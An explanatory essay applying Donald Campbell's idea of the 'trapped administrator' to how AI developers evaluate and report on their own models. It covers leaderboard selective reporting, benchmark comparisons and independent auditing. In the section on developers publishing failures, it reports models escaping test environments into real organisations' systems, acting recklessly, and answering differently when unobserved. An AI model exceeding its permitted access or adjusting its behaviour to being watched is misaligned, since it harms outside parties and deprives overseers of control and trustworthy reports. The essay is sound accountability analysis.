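# Donald Campbell's trapped administrator and the evaluation of AI by those with a stake in it

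## Why some officials cannot afford honest evaluation

A trapped administrator is an official who has promised so firmly that a reform will work that an honest evaluation of it has become too dangerous for them. The American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), where he asked why governments so seldom find out whether their social programmes do any good. He gave a technical reason, that good evaluations are hard to design, and a political one, that the people who order evaluations have to live with the results. Campbell was writing about government, but a company that tests its own AI system after telling customers it is safe is in a comparable position. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of his argument.

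The paper appeared at the end of a decade of expansion in American social policy. The first wave of President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society legislation, which aimed to reduce poverty and widen access to schooling and medical care, specifically provided for evaluation. Campbell wrote that most programmes still ended with no evaluation that anyone could interpret. He thought many people were plainly wrong to suppose that the United States was already keeping the programmes that worked and dropping the rest.

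Campbell's explanation starts with how reforms win approval. Politicians advocate a particular reform as though it were certain to succeed. But real improvement is hard to produce with the means a programme usually gets, so the result will probably fall short of the promise. An accurate measurement will expose the gap, and whoever made the promise will be blamed. Officials who understand this, Campbell says, "wisely" prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, above all where the results reach the press. Vague evidence and the lack of a proper comparison group offer them what he calls "safety under the cloak of ignorance", because both give officials more control over what gets said and soften criticism if the programme fails.

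Campbell uses the word "wisely" because avoiding a rigorous test is sensible once an official has made the promise. He is not accusing officials of stupidity or, for the most part, of dishonesty. Since avoiding the test is sensible, appeals to the official's conscience are unlikely to change much. The argument does not apply to an official who promised little, or whose reform brings large and obvious benefits, because that official has no reason to fear the figures.

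Two years later, in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, Campbell explained why officials promise so much, and called the problem the "overadvocacy trap". Getting any new programme through a legislature or a bureaucracy is extremely difficult, so its advocates are almost certain to exaggerate how much it will achieve and how sure they are. Rivals for the same office push one another to exaggerate more. Campbell thought that academic advisers fell into the trap too, by recommending policies with more confidence than their fields justified and then losing interest in what happened when a government took the advice.

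Even if nobody exaggerated, evaluation would threaten officials in a second way, because the records needed to judge a programme can also be used to judge the efficiency and honesty of the person running it. An official who was completely and justifiably confident in a job-training scheme might still not want outsiders going through its accounts. Campbell expected administrators to sabotage a measurement system that threatened them in this way. His evidence was limited to recurrent anecdotes about officials who tried to suppress unwelcome findings, and he also gave counterexamples. The United States published cost-of-living and unemployment figures that embarrassed the governments of the day, and ran censuses that led some states to lose seats in Congress.

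### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

Campbell's main example was a traffic campaign that he had studied with the sociologist H. Laurence Ross in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968). Motor accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for thirty days after a first conviction, sixty days after a second, and indefinitely after a third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint those who seemed lax. Suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956. The governor claimed that the programme had saved 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

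The arithmetic is right, but calling the result a "saving" assumes that the 1956 death toll would again have been 324 without the crackdown.

Campbell and Ross placed the two years in a longer series, from 1951 to 1959, and found that the toll varied a good deal even without a crackdown. The fall in 1956 was the largest in the series, but only trivially larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958, and less than half the size of the rise from 1954 to 1955. The toll for 1954 must therefore have been below 244, so a governor who used that year as the baseline would have had to announce an increase of over 40 deaths in the first year of the crackdown.

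Choosing 1955 as the baseline introduces regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one nearer the average, even if nobody does anything. Suppose that 280 people die on a state's roads in a typical year, and luck moves the figure up or down. A toll of 324 then reflects bad luck, which is no more likely than usual to happen again the next year. The best forecast for that year is 280, a fall of 44 with no change of policy. More generally, if a series has a steady average *m*, and the correlation between one value and the next is *r*, the expected value after an extreme value *x* is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). On average, the whole excess disappears when *r* is 0 and none of it does when *r* is 1.

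Campbell had too few annual figures to calculate the expected regression with any confidence, but monthly figures give some idea of its strength. Glass, in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (1968), took deaths per 100 million miles driven, removed the seasonal pattern, and estimated that only about 1% of a random shock to Connecticut's rate persisted into later months. One exceptionally bad month was therefore almost no help in predicting the next. December 1955 had the highest rate of any month since the start of 1951. The rate also usually fell between December and January, as it did in six of the eight winters in the data.

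Regression to the mean misleads an evaluator only when an extreme value helps bring about the treatment. Campbell and Ross point out that a tornado's timing doesn't depend on how bad the year has been. A governor, however, may act because the year was bad, and the toll of 1955 very likely caused the crackdown. Campbell drew on this for one of his several recipes for a favourable result, cynically advising trapped administrators to launch a reform in the very worst year and place, since on average things will then get better.

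The crackdown may still have worked. Campbell and his colleagues compared Connecticut with Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey, which had no similar change in enforcement. Death rates also fell in those states between 1955 and 1956, so some shared influence, such as the weather or safer cars, may account for part of Connecticut's improvement. But Connecticut's rate had been climbing towards that of its neighbours before 1955, and from 1956 on it fell faster than theirs. Regression can easily explain one drop after a peak, but it is much harder to explain the three further years of relative decline that way, and those years most impressed Campbell. Glass's test of the monthly difference between Connecticut and the other states also found a statistically significant shift. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had "some effect" beyond the "undeniable pseudo-effects of regression",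 but he did not estimate how many lives it saved. He also found side effects that the governor's figure did not include. Arrests for driving with a suspended licence rose markedly, and judges may have begun to acquit more drivers accused of speeding.

Campbell praised Governor Ribicoff's integrity in enforcing an unpopular measure and did not call him a trapped administrator. Still, the official statements that Campbell and Ross collected from 1956 show how much freedom loose evidence gives officials. In the spring, with ten fewer deaths than in the first three months of 1955, Ribicoff spoke of "positive proof" that people were driving better. By the beginning of September the difference had shrunk to one death, 194 against 195, and the authorities turned to other figures. Deaths had risen by 7% nationally, drivers in the state had covered 100 million more miles, and the total number of accidents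 had gone up, so a smaller proportion of them were fatal. This last argument treated an increase in accidents as good news. At the end of the year the simple count of deaths looked favourable again, and the governor returned to it. Because the state had not committed itself to one measure in advance, officials could always find one that favoured the programme without falsifying any figures.

### Policy A, then Policy B

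Campbell contrasts the trapped administrator with the experimental administrator, who defends a reform because the problem is important, not because the answer is certain, and who will try something else if the first attempt fails. If both ran the same programme and got the same disappointing results, the experimental administrator could publish them, having promised only to work on the problem, but for the trapped administrator they would contradict a public promise.

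Campbell therefore suggested that officials could escape the trap by changing what they advocate. An official should say that the problem is serious, that the government will try Policy A, and that it will shift to Policy B if there is no significant improvement after five years. Naming Policy B shows that Policy A was only one of several measures a sensible person could have supported, so the official need not lose their job if it fails. To address the second danger, the use of programme data against individuals, he proposed a general moratorium on research that evaluates particular administrators. Researchers would study only the policies an administrator could adopt.

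The Connecticut crackdown suggests that five years is about right, since the evidence that persuaded Campbell came from its second, third and fourth years. It also shows that the formula's condition, "no significant improvement", means little until someone has fixed the measure and the baseline. An official who can choose between 1954 and 1955 as the baseline after seeing the results can keep Policy A for as long as they like.

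The formula also does more for the official at the top than for the people underneath, whose jobs may depend on Policy A. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised this concern in "The Self-Evaluating Organization" (1972), which Van Evera (2002) summarises in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas*. Evaluation leads to change, which threatens the jobs and status of an organisation's present members, who also dominate its decisions. Evaluators have to act on behalf of "programs as yet unborn and clients that are unknown". Policy B is one of these programmes, because after five years Policy A will have an office, a budget and experienced staff, while Policy B will still be only a proposal. Policy A's staff can withhold or doctor the data, release it in exchange for leniency, or set up a competing unit to produce more favourable studies. A government might reduce this problem by starting Policy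 B early on a small scale, so that it also had defenders, but then two groups of employees would have a result to protect.

Van Evera allows that most private firms must do some self-evaluation to survive competition, so Wildavsky overgeneralised when he ended by wondering why organisations ever evaluate themselves. But Van Evera adds that even an official who sincerely wants to know the truth is safer not commissioning a technical study of a policy, because the study may find faults that the policy's managers could fix, and opponents who get hold of it can present those faults as proof that the policy is unworkable.

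By 1971 Campbell himself had lost faith in the remedy. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society* he reprinted his proposal and called it, in that form, "an inadequate solution", mainly because advocates of a programme compete with advocates of others. A candidate who offers a five-year trial will probably lose to a rival who promises a cure. Campbell thought this would hold even if voters and officials came to understand the problem much better. He also worried that a political machine could move from one policy to the next and blame every failure on the hazards of experiment, when the real cause was corruption. Yet he kept the advice against evaluating individuals, which is hard to reconcile with this worry, because research on particular administrators is one way a corrupt machine might be exposed.

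Campbell also took up an objection from a 1971 article by Shaver and Staines, who feared that a tentative leader would lack the determination to put a new programme into effect. He took this seriously, noting that doctors' faith in a medicine may itself help their patients, and that research on that effect might show how much an administrator's confidence matters. But the objection conflates determination to carry out a programme with confidence that it will work. Ribicoff could have enforced the speeding rules just as severely while admitting that nobody knew how many lives they would save. An evaluator needs severe enforcement, because a half-hearted trial provides little evidence about the policy. Campbell thought the Connecticut data were worth examining only because Ribicoff had been so thorough.

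Competition is the more serious difficulty. If legislatures and voters prefer confident advocates, most people who run programmes will have become trapped in the course of getting the job. Campbell did not know whether legislatures and voters do prefer them, or how strongly. His claim that tentativeness "seems doomed to failure" was a conjecture, as his original remedy had been, and he proposed to test it by examining real campaigns for new programmes and asking politicians whether a more cautious pitch could have succeeded. The public already accepts an admission of uncertainty in at least one setting, the pilot project, which people understand to be a trial that will spread if it works. That tolerance may not last. Campbell warned that once a government has adopted a programme as national policy, curiosity about its effects "may be less than zero".

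## How to check an AI developer's evaluation of its own system

Before reading a developer's test results, a reader can ask how much bad results would have hurt the company, given what it had promised. A company that has announced a release date and told investors to expect a safe and superior model has far more to lose than one that releases a prototype and calls it unreliable.

The most useful sign is whether the company named, before testing, a result that would stop the release. For example, it might commit to not releasing the model if it completes more than two of twenty specified attacks. Like Campbell's Policy B, this commitment gives the company an alternative to explaining away a bad result. A promise not to release "an unsafe model" doesn't qualify, because the company can decide what counts as unsafe after it has seen the results.

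Campbell's official is a better analogy for a company making claims about safety than for one making claims about everyday usefulness. Customers can try a product themselves, so they will soon notice if a company exaggerates how well its model writes code, but they have no such check on rare or dangerous failures. A company can also repair a model and test it again before anyone outside hears of the first result, whereas Governor Ribicoff could not repeat 1956. This makes a bad result less damaging to the company, but it also lets the company choose among several results.

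If the developer does look trapped, a reader can check its evaluation for the methods Campbell says officials use to get favourable results. He wrote much of this account as mock advice to them.

### Controlling what is published

Selective reporting, which means publishing only some results, usually the favourable ones, is one way to get the control over publicity that Campbell described. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described large-scale selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

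The researchers assembled data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test unreleased versions of a model under code names and then publish only the score of the version they chose to release. To count these versions, they collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Based on the answers, they attributed ten private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested them shortly before it released Llama 4. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta. Models can give wrong answers about their origin, so the counts are approximate.

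Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even when no version is better than another. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single error is below 15 points about 93% of the time, so the chance that all ten are below 15 is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about one half. The company therefore has a roughly even chance of publishing a score that is more than 15 points too high. The average exaggeration is also about 15 points, and it rises to about 20 with 27 versions.

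In general, the average exaggeration is *σ* × *e*(*N*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the error and *e*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *e*(*N*) is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few extra versions add most of the exaggeration.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. A summary in their paper gives about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from twenty, and the appendix explains the model behind the lower figure. Each simulated version had its own true score, so picking the top scorer mostly meant picking a better model. The random error after 3,000 votes was only 6.3 points, according to the appendix. For the best of twenty to gain 50 points, the scores must have a total standard deviation of about 27, nearly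 all of it from real differences. On these figures, the winner would lose only about 3 of its 50 points on average if the company retested it.

The site's operator, LMArena, made a similar objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and it estimated the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. The two sides' estimates are close for random error alone. The researchers' appendix gives 17.7 points for the best of fifty identical versions, but it uses an approximation that runs high, and the exact average is about 14.

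Singh and colleagues also submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but the tactic relies on noise, because a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

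The missing scores matter even where most of the gain is real. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that LMArena's first reply had skipped this point. He argued that the withdrawn scores would help people judge how well companies are building useful models. When a company publishes only one score, outsiders can't tell whether it succeeded on its first attempt or its twenty-seventh. The analogy with Campbell's official is imperfect here, because a company that tests 27 versions in private learns a great deal, while an official who avoids a proper evaluation stays as ignorant as the public.

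Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The researchers disclosed that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They still disagree about access to private testing. The researchers described it as an unstated privilege of a few preferred companies, while LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could use private testing, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself.

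The researchers asked the site's operator, LMArena, to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for instance to three at a time. It has done neither. LMArena initially promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The operator now calls itself Arena, and its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further. The policy treats any score from votes collected before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it requires a company that offers a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same one. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing to visitors, while it officially listed only 47 as retired.

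A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. New votes gradually remove the effect of a lucky score. But companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version they like, so the number of attempts stays hidden. Arena is stricter about models that are already public. Once such a test begins, the company cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. For any developer's evaluation, a reader should ask how many versions and tests came before the published result, and what happened to the others.

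### Starting from the worst point

Campbell's mock advice to launch a reform in the worst year and place exploits regression to the mean. He did not apply it to software, but his argument suggests that an AI developer could benefit from the same effect if it collects the requests its old model failed on, changes the model, and then measures progress on those same requests.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests, at random. Testers send it 1,000 requests and get 100 harmful answers. The company then makes a change that has no effect and sends those 100 requests again. About ten will produce harmful answers, and the company can announce a 90% reduction. Real failures are less random, because some requests trigger them reliably, so the false improvement will usually be smaller, though rarely zero.

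A reader can ask whether the company also reran the old model on the same requests. In the example, the old model would have "improved" by 90% on the second run too. Using a fresh set of requests, chosen without looking at either model's failures, would also avoid the problem. A reader can be just as suspicious of the choice of baseline, since a new model will look impressive beside the company's weakest earlier one.

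### Grateful testimonials

Campbell called testimonials from people who have had the treatment "the most dependable means of assuring a favorable evaluation". He expected them to be warmer when respondents are named, give their answers directly to the person who helped them, and will depend on that person in future. The same is true when the questions concern feelings instead of checkable facts, and when the programme picks the respondents. Customer quotations in a product announcement meet nearly all of these conditions, though this too is an inference from Campbell's list. The customer is named and has a continuing contract, and the developer decides whom to quote.

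A more elaborate study can have the same fault. Campbell pointed out that an evaluator can collect testimonials before and after a programme, and even from a randomly chosen comparison group, and still get a flattering result, because people know whether they received the benefit. An employer has this problem if it gives half its staff an AI assistant and then asks everyone how productive they feel.

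Arena's votes avoid much of this conflict of interest, since visitors don't know whose model they are judging and have no stake in its developer's success. But the votes measure what visitors like, and a developer can train a model for that. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the site was a version customised for human preference. Its score was therefore a poor guide to the model that people could download. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena released more than 2,000 of the customised model's comparisons for public review and said it was adding the publicly available version.

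It helps to ask whether anyone checked what the system did. Testing whether a program runs correctly is a better measure than asking the programmer whether they enjoyed writing it with AI.

### Comparing groups that differed from the start

Campbell also advised trapped administrators to publish comparisons in which the people who received the treatment were already more able. For a tutoring programme, he suggested comparing the children who finished it with those who dropped out or never came. The children who finish tend to have more stable families and more determination, so they will do better later even if the tutoring is worthless.

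An AI developer's table of scores, with its new model beside its competitors', can have a similar defect if the models took the test under different conditions. Campbell did not discuss such tables, but Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers reran all the comparison models under one setup for only eight of the reports. For 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a competitor's model, but a difference in scores may then reflect the test conditions rather than the models. Language models classified the reports, and a script confirmed that their quotations were genuine, but no human has yet checked the classifications. The study is also limited to reports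 from 2020 to 2026 and excludes companies that keep their models closed.

Rerunning every model is an improvement, but the developer still chooses the prompts, or instructions, they receive. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, on 11 datasets with about 40 reasonable prompts for each. The fifth-placed model rose to third when it received its best prompts and the others kept their standard ones. When one model received its best prompts and the others their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. This second arrangement could occur in a company's own announcement, where one party controls every prompt, but not on a public leaderboard where each developer sets only its own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen add that a developer can skew a comparison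 without intending to cheat, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

Developers can also prepare differently for the same test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on 500 questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. With no Arena data in the mixture, the model beat a fixed opponent 23.5% of the time. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7% of the time, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the model had improved at Arena's kind of question but not overall. LMArena replied that an AI judge had picked the winners, so the results do not show what would happen with human voters. That limits what the experiment proves about the leaderboard, but unequal preparation can still distort a comparison. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's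 data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third.

In a test for dangerous abilities, the incentive is reversed because a low score is the favourable result. A developer would gain by giving its own model poor instructions or too little time. One precaution is to remove the safeguards that normally restrict the model, so that the test measures its abilities without them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this in its cybersecurity tests. In either kind of test, a reader should ask whether every model had the same instructions, tools and number of attempts, and whether each had a fair chance to show what it could do.

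### When developers publish their failures

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also provide the best evidence against a cynical view of developers. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third, so the company could perhaps have kept the incidents quiet.

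In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew part of its first account. In July it had described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as intended). It now judged that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. It also admitted that its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which a fully trapped developer would have every reason to leave out.

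One possible explanation is that Anthropic resembles Campbell's experimental administrator in this respect. It says publicly that alignment is an unsolved problem and supports coordinated, verifiable pacing of AI development, so evidence of failure contradicts less of what it has promised. OpenAI's earlier disclosure may also have made it easier for Anthropic to come forward.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield drew a less comforting lesson from the July disclosures, arguing that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is another case of selective reporting. A published failure shows that a company is sometimes candid, but not how many failures it has kept to itself. Freedman has an interest in the argument because he heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification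 organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that would check developers' safety measures. The article supports a bill to create them. That is a reason to examine his remedy carefully, but the observation about disclosure doesn't depend on the remedy. For example, Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September.

Freedman and Hadfield's claim is too strong only if readers take it to mean that all such news comes from developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

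A developer's account of its own failure needs the same checks even when it is candid. Anthropic's milder July reading depended on something like a testimonial from the system under test, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, much as Campbell's respondents adjust their answers to the listener.

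The September account also reports that, in a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic designed the exercise to reproduce the kind of failure Mythos 5 had shown at its worst, so newer models would probably do better on it even if they were equally unreliable elsewhere. Anthropic's separate test of biased reasoning, which it kept out of training, is better evidence. The two newer models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on that test, although Anthropic designed it too.

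## How to make an evaluation of an AI system independent

Research on school programmes gives some idea of how much it matters who runs an evaluation. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research, to compare studies that a programme's developer had carried out or paid for with independent studies of the same programme. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the developers' studies still reported average effects 1.7 times as large, a gap known as the developer effect. If independent studies found that a reading course raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the developer's studies would typically find about 0.17.

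Wolf and colleagues could not establish its cause. They found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, whereas a government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report whatever the outcome. The choice of test may matter too. *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, a web page that collects related research, describes Cheung and Slavin's (2016) review of 645 education studies, in which effects were about twice as large when experimenters wrote their own tests as when they used independent ones.

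The gap seems to be even wider in crime prevention. *The Impact of Program Developers as Evaluators on Criminal Recidivism* (Petrosino and Soydan, 2005) combined 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people reoffending. The average benefit was about 0.47 standard deviations when the evaluators had helped to shape the programme, and almost zero when they were outsiders.

In *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* (2009), the criminologist Manuel Eisner discussed two explanations for why developers get better results when they evaluate their own programmes. According to the "cynical view", they have money or beliefs at stake, so they analyse the data in ways that favour the programme. According to the "high fidelity view", they make sure that staff deliver the programme properly.

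Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied that independent evaluators can be biased too, towards finding failure. An evaluator may come to see a programme's staff as opponents, or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Their example was a study of police patrols in Kansas City in the 1970s. Robbery changed substantially with the amount of patrolling, but the study covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the change to be statistically significant. The evaluators concluded that patrols made no difference, which misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial in 110 places found the opposite. The example is weak evidence of hostility, since a neutral evaluator could also run too small a study.

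Sherman and Strang also described their own 12 trials of restorative justice, in which offenders usually meet their victims. The eight trials that independent evaluators analysed showed more benefit than the four that Sherman and Strang analysed as developers. But those four all took place in Canberra, and the other eight in Indianapolis and Britain, so the difference may have had nothing to do with who did the analysis.

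The high-fidelity explanation is weaker for AI, because a finished model doesn't depend on motivated staff to deliver it. A developer may still know better than an outsider how to get its model to perform well. The possibility of bias towards failure applies more directly to AI, so an evaluator shouldn't profit from bad results any more than from good ones.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

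Those comparisons can't show what would happen if someone changed only the evaluators' incentives. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to making that change alone. The state requires many highly polluting factories to commission regular audits from private firms, and each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 factories. For two years, they assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

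Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they visited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the ordinary system had given them a reason to lie.

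The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. Measurements are also easier to repeat at a smokestack than in an AI company, because a smokestack reading is a single number with a legal limit, while evaluators still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe.

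### Who pays and who chooses

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for AI evaluation that quite closely resembles Gujarat's. The law would make AI companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it as it completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a testing plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which the original evaluator could not veto. Some of the proposal's authors work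 for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, and so might benefit from such a fund.

Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that judged mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave every agency a reason to be lenient, but an AI company that can shop around for an evaluator will gain even if all the evaluators are honest. Suppose each of four evaluators independently has a 30% chance of passing a doubtful AI system. The chance that all four fail it is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so a company that can try all four and publish only one verdict has a 76% chance of getting a pass it can publish.

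Companies currently choose their own evaluators, even when they don't pay them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is among the most detailed outside studies of an AI developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study, METR took no money from the company, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Refusing payment removes one incentive to please Anthropic, but METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future.

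OpenAI has a similar arrangement with several evaluators. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside the company. Using four makes OpenAI less dependent on any one evaluator's judgment, but OpenAI selected them all.

Separating payment from control works only if the money keeps coming. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million, which it could not take back, into a trust that holds the board members' contracts. Yet the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A compulsory fee would avoid this problem, provided the companies had no say in how much they paid.

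### What the evaluator gets to see

An unpaid evaluator can still be dependent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need the freedom to reach and publish their own conclusions, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and the ability to continue their work over time. In the 12 African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it relied on were at most partly independent. They count free computing credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them.

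METR's access to Anthropic was unusually deep. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. But Bot Mutiny also reports that midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but the decision shows that the company could remove a question from the study after it had begun.

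Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their questions, methods and access needs before testing, and justify any later changes. An outside authority would settle disputes about access, and evaluators could return a verdict of "insufficient evidence". Without that option, a company could gain by withholding data, because an evaluator who found no fault in an incomplete record might seem to have cleared the company.

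A report should also state how much the evaluator took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as the next goal for the leading developers and say that the top two are not yet feasible. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could expect more work if companies adopted it. These contributors therefore have a reason to overstate the need for audits, but little reason to admit that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

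### Who can cut or delay the report

METR's work at Anthropic produced findings that the company could not have welcomed. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

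The public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it understated how close the company was to a factor of two and how unsure it was of being below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it said that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey about the use of AI (METR, 2026).

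The larger study was harder for outsiders to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material.

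Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the redactions did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions. METR could also say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation, so readers must trust METR's judgment where another expert might disagree.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows that this much secrecy isn't inevitable. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about how fast a company is progressing is more useful to its competitors.

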